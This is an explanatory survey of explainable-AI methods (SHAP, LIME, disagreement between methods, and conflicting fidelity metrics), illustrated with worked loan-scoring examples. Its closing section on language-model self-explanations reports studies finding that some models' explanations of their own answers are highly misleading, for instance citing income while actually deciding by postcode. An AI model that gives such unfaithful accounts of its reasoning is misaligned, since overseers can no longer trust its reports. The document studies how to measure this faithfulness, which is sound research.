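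The loan result is weaker evidence than it looks because the test favored the winning version. For the type of model in that test, that version's score is the effect of setting a feature to its average, which is also what the test measured. The gene test did not favor its winner in this way. Together, the two results support the claim that the better version depends on whether the question is about the model or about the world.

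The two positions are partly compatible. Haufe and colleagues want strict definitions, but they also expect many of them. They write that "no single explanation can be the answer to all three questions" when a regulator checks for discrimination, a doctor looks for misleading features and a developer wants to remove unused inputs. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) take a middle position in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They regard faithfulness as one shared requirement that leaves several choices open, and they argue that the setting can settle some of those choices. Their example is the notice in which US creditors must tell people the principal reasons for turning them down. They examined one bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons and found that the purpose and rules of the notice justified some of the bank's choices but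 left others unresolved. A standard could fix the justified choices for credit notices without imposing them on hospitals.

### Which differences to keep

A difference between two studies is worth keeping if the researchers can justify it by the task, the reader or the purpose. For example, they can justify leaving age out of advice to an applicant, or giving a developer more detail than a customer. Forcing such studies into one format would make their results easier to compare but less useful to the people who need the explanations.

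Other differences are accidental and help no reader, such as when one of two teams studying the same loan decisions leaves its SHAP reference value out of the report. New definitions also add to the confusion if other researchers don't adopt them. Benchekroun and colleagues hoped to begin standardising the field by defining three terms. They call a model interpretable if a user can understand how its inputs relate to its outputs, but many other researchers reserve the word for models simple enough to read directly.

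Even a justified difference between studies makes them harder to compare if the reports don't mention it. Cinà and colleagues suggest that medical guidelines could leave the choice of technique open but require an argument for it. The same rule would make studies easier to compare in any field. A team using SHAP would have to state whether it wants the scores to explain the model or the world.

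## How the settings of an explanation method change its result

Two teams can use SHAP to explain the same loan decision to the same officer and report different scores, because SHAP leaves several choices to its user. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the choice that often matters most is how to define a feature's absence.

### The Shapley formula

SHAP takes its formula from a 1953 paper on cooperative games by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. The formula divides a game's winnings among its players. In SHAP the players are features and the winnings are the model's output. The score of feature i is:

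φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

- n is the number of features.
- S is a group of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The sum Σ runs over every such group, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present.
- v(S with i) − v(S) is the change in the output when feature i joins the group.
- The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The exclamation marks are factorials, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

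The score is the average change that feature i makes across all orderings. Lundberg and Lee proved that only these scores satisfy three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the scores and the starting value add up to the model's output. But the proof applies only after the user has chosen how to calculate v(S), and different choices produce different scores.

### One applicant, two rankings

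Suppose a bank calculates a loan score as f = 4a + 3b + 2ac, where a is the repayment record, b is income and c is years employed, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant with the top value for all three gets a score of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9.

To calculate v(S), the analyst keeps the applicant's values for the features in S and uses reference values for the rest. Here are the results for two references:

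| Features present | Reference (0, 0, 0) | Reference (0.8, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.2 |
| a | 4 | 4 |
| b | 3 | 6.2 |
| c | 0 | 4.8 |
| a and b | 7 | 7 |
| a and c | 6 | 6 |
| b and c | 3 | 7.8 |
| All three | 9 | 9 |

With three features, the fraction in the formula is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it holds one feature and 1/3 when it holds two. With the reference (0, 0, 0), the scores are:

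a: 1/3 × (4 − 0) + 1/6 × (7 − 3) + 1/6 × (6 − 0) + 1/3 × (9 − 3) = 5

b: 3, because income adds 3 whatever else is present

c: 1/3 × (0 − 0) + 1/6 × (6 − 4) + 1/6 × (3 − 3) + 1/3 × (9 − 7) = 1

With the reference (0.8, 0, 0), they are:

a: 1/3 × (4 − 3.2) + 1/6 × (7 − 6.2) + 1/6 × (6 − 4.8) + 1/3 × (9 − 7.8) = 1

b: 3, as before

c: 1/3 × (4.8 − 3.2) + 1/6 × (6 − 4) + 1/6 × (7.8 − 6.2) + 1/3 × (9 − 7) = 1.8

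The repayment record drops from the most important feature to the least important, although the model, the applicant and the method are the same. Both sets of scores are correct. The scores 5, 3 and 1 add up to 9, which is how much higher the applicant scored than someone with zero on every scale. The scores 1, 3 and 1.8 add up to 5.8, which is how much higher she scored than someone with a good repayment record and a total of 3.2. If the reference person's repayment record were 1, the same as hers, her record would get a score of 0.

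### The choice and size of the reference data

SHAP users usually supply many reference rows, often a random sample of the training data, and each score is an average over those rows. If half the bank's reference rows were (0, 0, 0) and half were (0.8, 0, 0), repayment record and income would tie at 3. In a sample of 100 rows, repayment record would score 3.4 and rank first if 60 of the rows were (0, 0, 0), but if only 40 were, it would score 2.6 and income would rank first.

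In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They trained a neural network on 31,442 admissions to predict death in hospital, then used SHAP to explain its predictions for another 13,476. They drew 100 reference samples of each size they tested, from 100 to 1,000 rows. The SHAP documentation suggests that 100 rows are enough, but at that size the scores varied considerably from sample to sample. The variance of the score for age was 93% lower with 1,000 rows than with 100.

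The rankings improved less. The team split each ranking into quarters and measured how well pairs of rankings agreed. Agreement on which features belonged in each quarter rose from 0.87 out of 1 with 100 rows to 0.92 with 1,000. Agreement on the exact order within the quarters rose from 0.43 to only 0.64. The middle of the ranking was the least stable. Two hospitals with the same model and similar patients could therefore agree on which features matter most but disagree on which is eighth and which is ninth. The experiment covers one dataset and one kind of network, so other models may need more or fewer rows.

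In images, the equivalent choice is what to put in place of a hidden patch. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied a network that finds floodwater in radar images. Their explanation method alters one patch at a time and records how the predicted probabilities change. They varied the size and shape of the patches and tried five replacements, including the darkest value in the image, pixels from elsewhere and the patch's own pixels in shuffled order. Some of the heatmaps contradicted one another. Replacement values can have a physical meaning in radar images. Calm water usually looks dark, so filling a patch with the darkest value could make dry land look flooded.

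### LIME's steps, sampling and random seeds

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, runs the model on variants of a case and fits a weighted sum of features to the outputs. The user chooses the number of variants, the maximum number of features, how to alter the case, and how to measure the distance D between a variant and the original. The user also sets σ, the width of the neighbourhood, and LIME weights each variant in the fit by exp(−D²/σ²).

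The width can change the result substantially. A variant at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.02 when the width is 0.5, and this weight rises to 0.37 at a width of 1 and 0.78 at a width of 2. With a narrow width, the explanation describes how the model behaves very close to the applicant, while a wide one makes it average over people who are quite unlike her.

The standard LIME software has another setting that papers can easily fail to report. By default, it sorts each numerical feature into four bins and scores the effect of the applicant being in a particular bin. With binning off, it scores the effect of a small change in the feature's value. One paper's LIME score for income may therefore measure the effect of being in the top quarter of earners, while another's measures the effect of a small raise.

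Because LIME generates its variants at random, two runs can give different explanations of the same prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Kernel SHAP, the most widely used general version of SHAP, also samples at random when there are too many groups of features to try all of them.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, reran SHAP and LIME with new random seeds and compared how they ranked a model's 12 features. The model, a random forest, predicted whether each of 120 people from a 1994 US census dataset earned more than $50,000. The median correlation between the rankings from two runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, where 1 means an identical order. The top three features usually stayed the same with either method. However, SHAP had an advantage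 because it tried 1,500 groups of features on 40 reference rows each, while LIME used 5,000 variants.

The random seed probably matters more when an explanation is limited to a few features. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) illustrates Kernel SHAP's instability with four-feature explanations. If the fourth and fifth features have nearly equal scores, a new seed can change which one appears.

Patel also tested a change in data preparation, keeping the model fixed but grouping ages into three broad bands, so that everyone under about 41 was entered as 29.2. Only 5.8% of the predicted classes changed. For 94% of the people, the predicted class stayed the same while SHAP's score for age moved further than it did in 95% of the comparisons between seeds. The 94% figure is so high partly because SHAP varied little between seeds. The median change was about 2 percentage points of predicted probability. The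 top three features usually stayed the same, so the banding matters mainly to readers who quote the size of the age effect.

### Correlated features

Both versions of SHAP that Chen and colleagues compared come from Lundberg and Lee's paper. It defines v(S) as the average prediction for cases that match the explained case on the features in S, then simplifies the calculation by assuming that the features are independent. Statisticians call the first version conditional and the simplified one marginal.

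*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to show how much the scores can differ. Part of the model's output is p + 2q. The input p is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and q varies around p with a standard deviation of 1. When p and q both equal 1, the marginal scores are 1 for p and 2 for q.

For the conditional scores, an analyst who knows only that p is 1 expects q to be 1 as well, which gives an output of 3. One who knows only that q is 1 expects p to be about 0.76, which gives 2.76. Averaging over the two possible orders gives:

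p: 1/2 × (3 − 0) + 1/2 × (3 − 2.76) = 1.62

q: 1/2 × (2.76 − 0) + 1/2 × (3 − 3) = 1.38

Marginal Shapley values rank feature q first, while conditional ones rank feature p first. Credit data contain many linked features, such as a customer's age and account balance. Sarpong and Commey call a Shapley value "an underdetermined quantity" if it is reported without its version. They recommend reporting marginal scores by default for tree-based models of tabular data, and also discussing conditional scores where features are structurally linked.

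### The disagreement problem

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when different methods explain the same prediction. They first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable, and looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

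The team turned these answers into six measures. Applied to the two explanations of the loan score above, with all three features counted as top features, they give:

| Measure | What it calculates | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 100% |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in the same position | 0% |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear with the same sign | 100% |
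| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0% |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 33% |

A paper could thus report either complete agreement or no agreement between the same two explanations. The number of top features compared also affects the score. For one dataset, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Any two lists of five must share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 60%.

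One study compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply a model's output changes with each input. The data covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For methods that rely on sampling, the researchers used enough samples that adding more made little difference, so chance explains little of the disagreement between methods.

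For a neural network that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

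In a separate survey, the team showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Respondents chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time when it was an option. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. Another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, which favors plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful to the model.

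The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of respondents used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements between explanations. This is based on the 14 people who said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no solution and two suggested using a metric such as fidelity. The figure shows that some people work this way, but 14 people are too few to show how common it is.

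### Reducing disagreement or expecting it

One proposed remedy, *WISCA* (2025), puts the scores of several explanation methods on a common scale and combines them, giving less weight to scores that are far apart or uncertain. An earlier proposal, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree more. This produces a different model, and agreement between methods does not prove that any of them is right.

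Merging can also hide a useful difference. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes a case in which an image model's explanations appear stable under one heatmap method and unstable under another. The developer could not tell from a combined score which result should decide whether to use the model. In the loan example, averaging the two explanations would give repayment record and income 3 each, which answers neither of the original questions.

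Herbinger and colleagues try to remove the causes of disagreement instead. They trace it to correlated features and to interactions, such as the 2ac term in the loan score, which methods credit differently. Their procedure splits the data into regions where both effects are weaker and explains each region separately. They tested it on hourly bicycle rentals with three kinds of model. For explanations of individual predictions, a single split cut the disagreement caused by interactions to 26–30% of its original level, and three rounds of splitting cut it to 3% or 4%. Disagreement between marginal and conditional effects fell to 11–16% of its original level after three rounds. The drawback is that users get up to eight explanations instead of one, and the team acknowledges that smoothly changing effects may need many regions.

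Sarpong and Commey argue that much reported disagreement is to be expected because the methods calculate different quantities. In the loan score example, with binning off and a very narrow neighbourhood, LIME approximates the effect of a small change in each feature. For this applicant, the effects are 4 + 2c = 6 for repayment record, 3 for income and 2a = 2 for years employed, if the features have similar spreads. LIME would therefore rank repayment record first, while SHAP ranks it last because it measures the effect of her differences from the reference (0.8, 0, 0).

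They suggest checking for such differences before reporting a disagreement. Both methods should explain the same output and use the same features, reference values and definition of absence. The researchers should also measure how much of the gap comes from sampling error. Only a gap that remains after these checks counts as a substantive disagreement. The loan example fails the checks because the two methods use different reference values.

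This view is persuasive for methods with different definitions, but it doesn't help a practitioner who has to act on one explanation. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* argues that if methods measure different things, a test with one method cannot show that a model's explanations are stable in general.

Changing the model can also change the explanation, even if the predictions stay the same. Krishna and colleagues kept the model fixed, but *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that agree in their predictions and attributes their different explanations to the type of model. If two SHAP studies conflict, readers should therefore check whether one used a neural network and the other decision trees.

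### Settings to find before comparing papers

| Setting | What the paper should state |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The type of model, and whether the scores explain a probability, a class or another output |
| Features | What counts as one feature, and any binning or grouping |
| Reference data | The exact values, or the source, number and selection of the rows |
| Absent features | Whether the method fills them in with or without regard to the features present |
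| SHAP | The version, the number of feature groups sampled and any limit on the features named |
| LIME | The number of variants, distance measure, width, limit on features and whether binning was on |
| Randomness | The seeds, the number of runs and the variation between them |
| Overall ranking | How the team combined scores for single cases |

Differences in the first four rows usually mean that the scores measure different things, so their sizes are not comparable. If only the number of samples or the seeds differ, the reader can compare the scores after allowing for the variation between runs.

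"Default settings" is a sufficient description only if the paper also names the software and its version. To get a clean comparison, Patel had to turn off LIME's default binning and a default feature-selection step in Kernel SHAP that can set some scores to exactly zero. A full description can fit in one paragraph, as in Sarpong and Commey's example for a credit-risk model, which covers the 14 features, the 1,000 reference rows, the marginal version of SHAP and a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio.

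## How the choice of metric changes the verdict

Two teams can use the same explanation method with the same settings and still disagree about the quality of its explanations, because each must also choose a metric. An example is the loan score f = 4a + 3b + 2ac, where a is repayment record, b is income and c is years employed. For an applicant whose values are all 1, SHAP ranked the features a, b, c with the reference (0, 0, 0) and b, c, a with the reference (0.8, 0, 0). A single fidelity metric can score either ranking higher, depending on one number in its settings.

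### Twelve properties or seven

Nauta and colleagues grouped the metrics they found under twelve properties, and later reviews adopted their list. Dembinsky and colleagues reduced it to seven by keeping the properties a computer can score without human input, merging those that are hard to separate in practice, and adding two new ones.

| Property in the newer list | What the explanation method should do | Closest of the twelve |
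|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Reflect the model's true reasoning | Correctness, completeness |
| Plausibility | Match human expectations | Coherence, contrastivity, most of context |
| Parsimony | Keep explanations short | Compactness, covariate complexity |
| Continuity | Give similar cases similar explanations | Continuity |
| Consistency | Give the same explanation when run again | Part of consistency |
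| Coverage | Explain every case | None |
| Efficiency | Run fast and work on many models | None |

The newer list omits controllability (how users interact with an explanation), composition (its layout) and confidence (whether it comes with a probability). Under consistency, Nauta and colleagues include the idea that different models trained on the same data should get similar explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this idea because two models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning.

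Dembinsky and colleagues went through 1,459 papers, read 866 in full and kept 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. Their search ended on 15 January 2025, a year before the journal version appeared. They found more than 400 metrics and sorted them into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly measure fidelity, by far the most for any property, while one measures efficiency. The team recommends putting fidelity first when in doubt, because an explanation that need not be correct could be completely arbitrary.

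Few of these metrics come with a threshold for a good score. A fidelity of 0.7 is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and the team advises comparing it with the score of a random or naive explanation on the same cases. For explanations in text, only two of the 41 groups have direct support in the literature: comparing the text with a known answer, and checking that similar inputs get similar texts. The team thinks another 15 could be adapted, but found no paper that had done so.

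### Deletion, step by step

Deletion is a fidelity metric that replaces each feature with a fill value, starting with the highest ranked. The researcher records the model's score after each replacement until no original values remain, then plots the scores against the share of features replaced. The metric is the area under this curve. A lower area is better because it means the highest-ranked features were the ones that kept the score high.

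With three features the curve has three segments. The area of each is the average of the scores at its two ends, multiplied by a width of one third. Here are the results for both rankings of the loan applicant's features:

| Order of deletion | Fill value | Scores along the way | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | (0, 0, 0) | 9, 3, 0, 0 | (6 + 1.5 + 0) / 3 = 2.50 |
| b, c, a | (0, 0, 0) | 9, 6, 4, 0 | (7.5 + 5 + 2) / 3 = 4.83 |
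| a, b, c | (0.8, 0, 0) | 9, 7.8, 4.8, 3.2 | (8.4 + 6.3 + 4) / 3 = 6.23 |
| b, c, a | (0.8, 0, 0) | 9, 6, 4, 3.2 | (7.5 + 5 + 3.6) / 3 = 5.37 |

The ranking a, b, c scores better when the fill value is all zeros, but b, c, a scores better when it is (0.8, 0, 0). Each ranking beats all five other rankings when the fill value equals the reference value that SHAP used to produce it. If a team uses zeros for both values and reports that its explanation won, the result partly reflects that choice.

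Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 studies in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*. They cite earlier work in which fidelity results for tabular data often changed with the test's parameters, and warn that a result may come from the evaluation method rather than from the quality of the explanation.

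Deletion also assumes that the model behaves sensibly on the altered cases. An applicant with a perfect income and zeros everywhere else may resemble nobody in the training data, and the model's output for her may be close to a guess. One remedy, Remove and Retrain, deletes the top features from the training data and trains a new model on what is left. If the new model is much less accurate, the features were informative. But Dembinsky and colleagues point out that this evaluates an explanation method on average, not its explanation of any one case. Retraining also changes the model, so a bank could not use this test to check the reasons it gave one applicant.

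### Fidelity metrics that contradict each other

Deletion uses only the order of the features, not the size of their scores. With the reference (0, 0, 0), SHAP gives features a, b and c scores of 5, 3 and 1. LIME with a narrow neighbourhood approximates the effects of small changes in each feature, which are 6, 3 and 2. Both explanations rank the features in the order a, b, c, so they tie on deletion at 2.50.

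Infidelity, a metric from 2019, does use the sizes of the scores. The researcher replaces some features, adds up their scores to predict how far the output should fall, and squares the difference between the predicted and actual falls. Infidelity is the average of these squares, and lower is better. In the loan example, which method has the lower infidelity depends on how many features the researcher replaces at once. If the researcher replaces one feature at a time with zero, the loan score falls by 6, 3 or 2. These falls match the small-change effects, so their infidelity is 0, while SHAP's is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. If the researcher replaces all three features at once, the loan score falls by 9. The SHAP scores add up to 9, so their infidelity is 0, while the small-change effects add up to 11, so theirs is (11 − 9)² = 4.

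Two other fidelity metrics apply to explanations that simply name the important features. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's output when those features are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those features are kept, and lower is better. Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 90%, and that it treats debt as serious mainly in combination with a missed payment:

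| Explanation names | Risk without that feature | Comprehensiveness | Risk from that feature alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 40% | 50 points | 20% | 70 points |
| Short employment | 70% | 20 points | 30% | 60 points |

The explanation that cites debt scores higher on comprehensiveness than the one that cites short employment, but lower on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that for any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, there is a model and a case where the two metrics rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

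### Stability, sparsity and known answers

A stability metric tests whether similar cases get similar explanations. The researcher changes a case slightly, generates a new explanation, and divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. A common version reports the largest ratio found, and lower scores are better.

For the loan score, lowering years employed from 1 to 0.9 changes the SHAP scores from 5, 3, 1 to 4.9, 3, 0.9. The distance between the two sets of scores is 0.14, and dividing it by the 0.1 change in the input gives a ratio of 1.4. The small-change effects go from 6, 3, 2 to 5.8, 3, 2, a ratio of 2, so SHAP looks more stable. If the repayment record is lowered from 1 to 0.9 instead, SHAP looks less stable. Its scores change to 4.5, 3, 0.9, a ratio of 5.1, while the ratio for the small-change effects is still 2.

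The metric is based on the assumption that a small change in the case should not change the reasons much. In this model, a small change should alter the reasons a little, because the repayment record counts for more when the applicant has worked longer. An explanation method that gave every applicant the same three scores would be perfectly stable, but the scores would provide no information about this particular applicant.

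Sparsity measures parsimony, and its simplest version counts the features whose scores exceed a threshold. If the threshold is 25% of the highest score, SHAP's scores of 5, 3 and 1 include two important features, and the small-change effects of 6, 3 and 2 include three. At a threshold of 55%, SHAP still has two, but the small-change effects have only one. The metric is based on the assumption that fewer features make an explanation easier to understand, which only a test with people can confirm.

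The last approach compares an explanation with a known answer, often called ground truth. It is the most common of the 41 groups, with 119 papers. In 69 of them, the answer came from people who marked the parts of an image or text they considered relevant, or from existing labels such as object outlines. Agreement with these marks or labels is evidence that an explanation is plausible. If the model relies on the background of a photograph, a faithful heatmap will score badly.

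The other 50 papers used synthetic data. Researchers choose which features determine the outcome, train a model on the data, and check whether the explanation finds those features. This can measure fidelity if the model learned the intended rule and not another that works equally well. But if a model reproduced the loan formula exactly, researchers would know from the formula alone that all three features matter, but not whether a or b should rank first. Some benchmarks calculate the ranking with gradients or Shapley values, which favors explanation methods that calculate the same thing.

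### Same name, different formula

Other terms besides fidelity also have several meanings. Velmurugan and colleagues compared the terms in five earlier reviews of evaluation. "Completeness" meant the number of cases an explanation covers in one review and the amount of the model's behaviour it describes in others. One review used "faithfulness" for agreement with prior knowledge, which most researchers call plausibility. The reviews also used different terms, "stability", "continuity" and "robustness", for the same requirement that similar cases get similar explanations.

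"Sufficiency" has two quite different formulas. In the version above, the researcher keeps only the named features and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In the other, the researcher finds cases with similar explanations and counts how many have the same predicted class. If one paper reports a sufficiency of 0.9 and another reports 0.1, the gap may reflect only the difference in formulas, especially since a high value is good in one and bad in the other.

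Even when the formula is the same, software can produce different numbers. Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, calculated infidelity with the original program and with three toolkits, using each one's default settings. They explained the classification of one handwritten digit with three methods:

| Program | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
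| Original | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

The team attributes the differences to how each program alters the input by default. All four programs rank the methods in the same order, but the gaps between the methods differ. Saliency's infidelity is about 5% higher than GradientShap's in Captum and about 200 times as high in Quantus. The test used only one image, so it can't establish that the order would usually stay the same across programs. It does rule out comparing raw values from papers that used different toolkits, and the team calls such comparisons "meaningless" unless the reader knows the toolkit and its parameters.

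### Seventeen explanation methods on twenty metrics

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) measured how often metrics conflict. They applied 17 methods that produce heatmaps to three types of data: images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. They used three datasets for each type and three models for each dataset. Of the 20 metrics, 11 measured fidelity, six measured stability, and three measured what the team calls complexity, which is close to sparsity. The team scored each of the resulting 7,560 combinations on 50 cases.

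Because the raw scores have no common scale, the team converted them to ranks and tested whether metrics for the same property agreed on a method's rank more than random rankings would. On images, the metrics usually passed this test for Kernel SHAP and two related methods, but for four other methods they passed only about 27% of the time. The amount of disagreement was similar across datasets and models.

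The fidelity ranks of three methods on images show how large the conflicts can be. Rank 1 is best and 17 is worst.

| Metric | What it checks | Occlusion | LRP attention | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | Does the output fall as the top pixels turn black? | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Region perturbation | Does it fall as random values replace the top patches? | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| ROAD | Does accuracy fall as blended values replace the top pixels? | 8 | 1 | 10 |
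| Faithfulness correlation | Do the scores track the effect of blacking out random sets of pixels? | 2 | 16 | 14 |
| Sufficiency | Do cases with similar heatmaps get the same prediction? | 10 | 17 | 9 |

Researchers who used only the first three metrics would recommend LRP attention, a method for transformer networks, but those who used only the last two would rank it near the bottom. The team attributes occlusion's mixed results to its similarity to region perturbation. Occlusion covers one block of the image at a time and records how far the output falls, and region perturbation tests heatmaps in almost the same way. Occlusion therefore does well on region perturbation and badly on metrics that change individual pixels. The metrics also use different fill values, so some of the conflicts may come from the fill rather than the formula, as in the loan example.

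Klein and colleagues found that rankings carried over well between datasets and between models within one type of data, but not between types. For example, LIME's average fidelity rank was 14.7 out of 17 on images and 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds, where no method did better. The team advises against using LIME and Kernel SHAP on large, complex inputs, but this may be too harsh because the benchmark allowed each of them only 10 samples per explanation. Patel gave LIME 5,000 samples for a model with 12 features. Klein and colleagues checked whether other reasonable settings would change the results, but only for the five best-ranked methods.

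Expected Gradients, a relative of SHAP that averages over many reference values, was the benchmark's overall winner. None of the 18 earlier studies that the team compared had tested it. The team describes it as consistently among the best for fidelity and stability and recommends it as a first choice. The team's results support this for images and medical scans but not for point clouds, where Expected Gradients had an average fidelity rank of 8 out of 14. On images, it came last for complexity.

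The complexity rankings are doubtful because all three complexity metrics treat each pixel separately, so scattered single pixels score better than one compact region. Grad-CAM's heatmaps scored as complex, although the team thought them more localised and less noisy than most. The team recommends developing new metrics or going back to careful tests with people.

The team proposes that future studies use many different metrics, rank the methods under each one separately, and report how much the ranks vary as well as their average. This is better than averaging raw scores, because a metric with values in the millions would dominate the average. But an average rank still depends on which metrics are included. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion all change an image a few pixels at a time and tend to rank methods alike, so including all three counts one idea three times. ROAD, which aims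 to avoid the unnatural images that such metrics create, correlates negatively with them. Adding two more metrics like ROAD could change the order without revealing anything new about the explanations.

### Testing the metrics themselves

If metrics conflict, it makes sense to test the metrics themselves, and Shanklin and colleagues describe two efforts to do so. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of measuring mental traits, and found that heatmap metrics do not all measure the same notion of fidelity. Chan and colleagues checked how often each metric scores a faithful explanation above a random one.

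These tests can expose a bad metric. No study should rely on a metric that doesn't distinguish an explanation from random scores. But the tests can't resolve every conflict between metrics, because two reliable metrics can measure different things. For example, an explanation that names debt could mean that the prediction depends on debt, which comprehensiveness measures, or that debt is enough to produce the prediction, which sufficiency measures.

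Shanklin and colleagues think most conflicts between fidelity metrics are of this kind. They rewrite eight metrics in a common form with three parts: which altered cases to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. On this view, researchers should ask what claim an explanation is being used to make, instead of looking for one correct metric. Their paper also quotes a bleaker conclusion from an earlier study, that some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

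The argument works well for comprehensiveness and sufficiency but is less useful for choosing fill values. For example, US guidance on credit denials describes as acceptable two ways to find the main reasons for a denial: comparing the applicant with the average of those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or with the average of all applicants. Both averages are sensible reference values, but they can produce different rankings. The setting rules out an arbitrary row of zeros, but two studies could still choose different fill values.

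### What toolkits and benchmarks settle

Le and colleagues found 86 metrics in 17 toolkits, which are software packages with ready-made metrics. They considered Quantus the obvious choice for most developers of explanation methods because it was mature and well documented, and it covered six of Nauta's twelve properties, more than any other toolkit. Five of the twelve properties had no metric in any toolkit.

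Teams that use the same toolkit, version and settings can be confident they are using the same formula. This removes the differences in the infidelity table, which readers could not detect from the metric's name. Teams still have to choose the metric, though, and the toolkit's default fill value may suit images better than loan data. Le and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the version and every setting, and to use several metrics.

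A benchmark also fixes the data, and sometimes the models. OpenXAI contains real datasets on credit and criminal justice and a synthetic one with 5,000 rows and 20 features. It measures how closely an explanation matches the known answer, how much the prediction changes when the top features change, and how stable the explanation is. Developers can submit their results to a public ranking. Klein and colleagues have published their 326,790 heatmaps and the scores, so anyone can test a new metric on the same heatmaps without producing them again.

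Public rankings can also be misleading. Dembinsky and colleagues note that many methods for producing counterfactuals are already designed to optimize the qualities that metrics measure, such as closeness to the original case. A good score on such a metric is therefore weak evidence.

Results on synthetic data may not carry over to real models. Synthetic data usually follow a simple rule and contain no unexpected shortcuts, while a bank's data contain overlapping features and follow a rule that nobody knows. In the loan example, a method could correctly recover the three features of the formula and still give misleading explanations for real applications, where income and years employed rise together. LIME's rank also changed between images and point clouds, which shows that a method's standing can depend heavily on the type of data.

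Failure on synthetic data is more informative than success. A method that fails in an easy case, by missing features the model is known to use, is unlikely to do better in a hard one. Researchers could use synthetic benchmarks to eliminate methods and then test the remaining ones on the model they want to explain. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly argue that metrics that need special data or models mostly suit researchers judging a method in general, and are less useful to practitioners with a fixed application.

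### Language models that explain their own answers

A large language model can answer a question and then write a justification, which researchers call a self-explanation. The justification is fluent and often plausible, but it doesn't score individual features. Researchers therefore can't test it by deleting features in order of their scores, and have developed other metrics.

One test of faithfulness inserts a word or phrase into the question and records whether the model's decision changes and whether its explanation mentions the insertion. A faithful explanation should mention the insertion if it changed the decision and omit it otherwise. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes Phi-CCT, a metric that measures the correlation between these two records across a dataset. Suppose a researcher makes 100 insertions. Twenty change the decision, and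 the explanations mention 15 of those. The other 80 change nothing, but the explanations mention 20 of them. The correlation is 0.42, where 1 would be perfect. A model cannot improve its score by mentioning every insertion, because the correlation is undefined when the record of mentions never varies.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related questions. The team tested 18 models, including versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude, on 7,000 altered cases from datasets on health, business and ethics. Models' explanations of their own answers improved the predictions by 11–37% on the paper's normalised scale. These self-explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which the team takes as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves.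 But 5–15% of the self-explanations were highly misleading.

An explanation can help people predict a model's decisions without describing how the model makes them. If a model rejects loan applicants because of their postcode but its explanation cites low income, an observer will often still predict its decisions correctly, because postcode and income are correlated. Only cases that change one and not the other would reveal the mistake. *NeuroFaith* (2025) therefore picks out the key concepts in an explanation and tests whether the model's internal representations of them influence its prediction.

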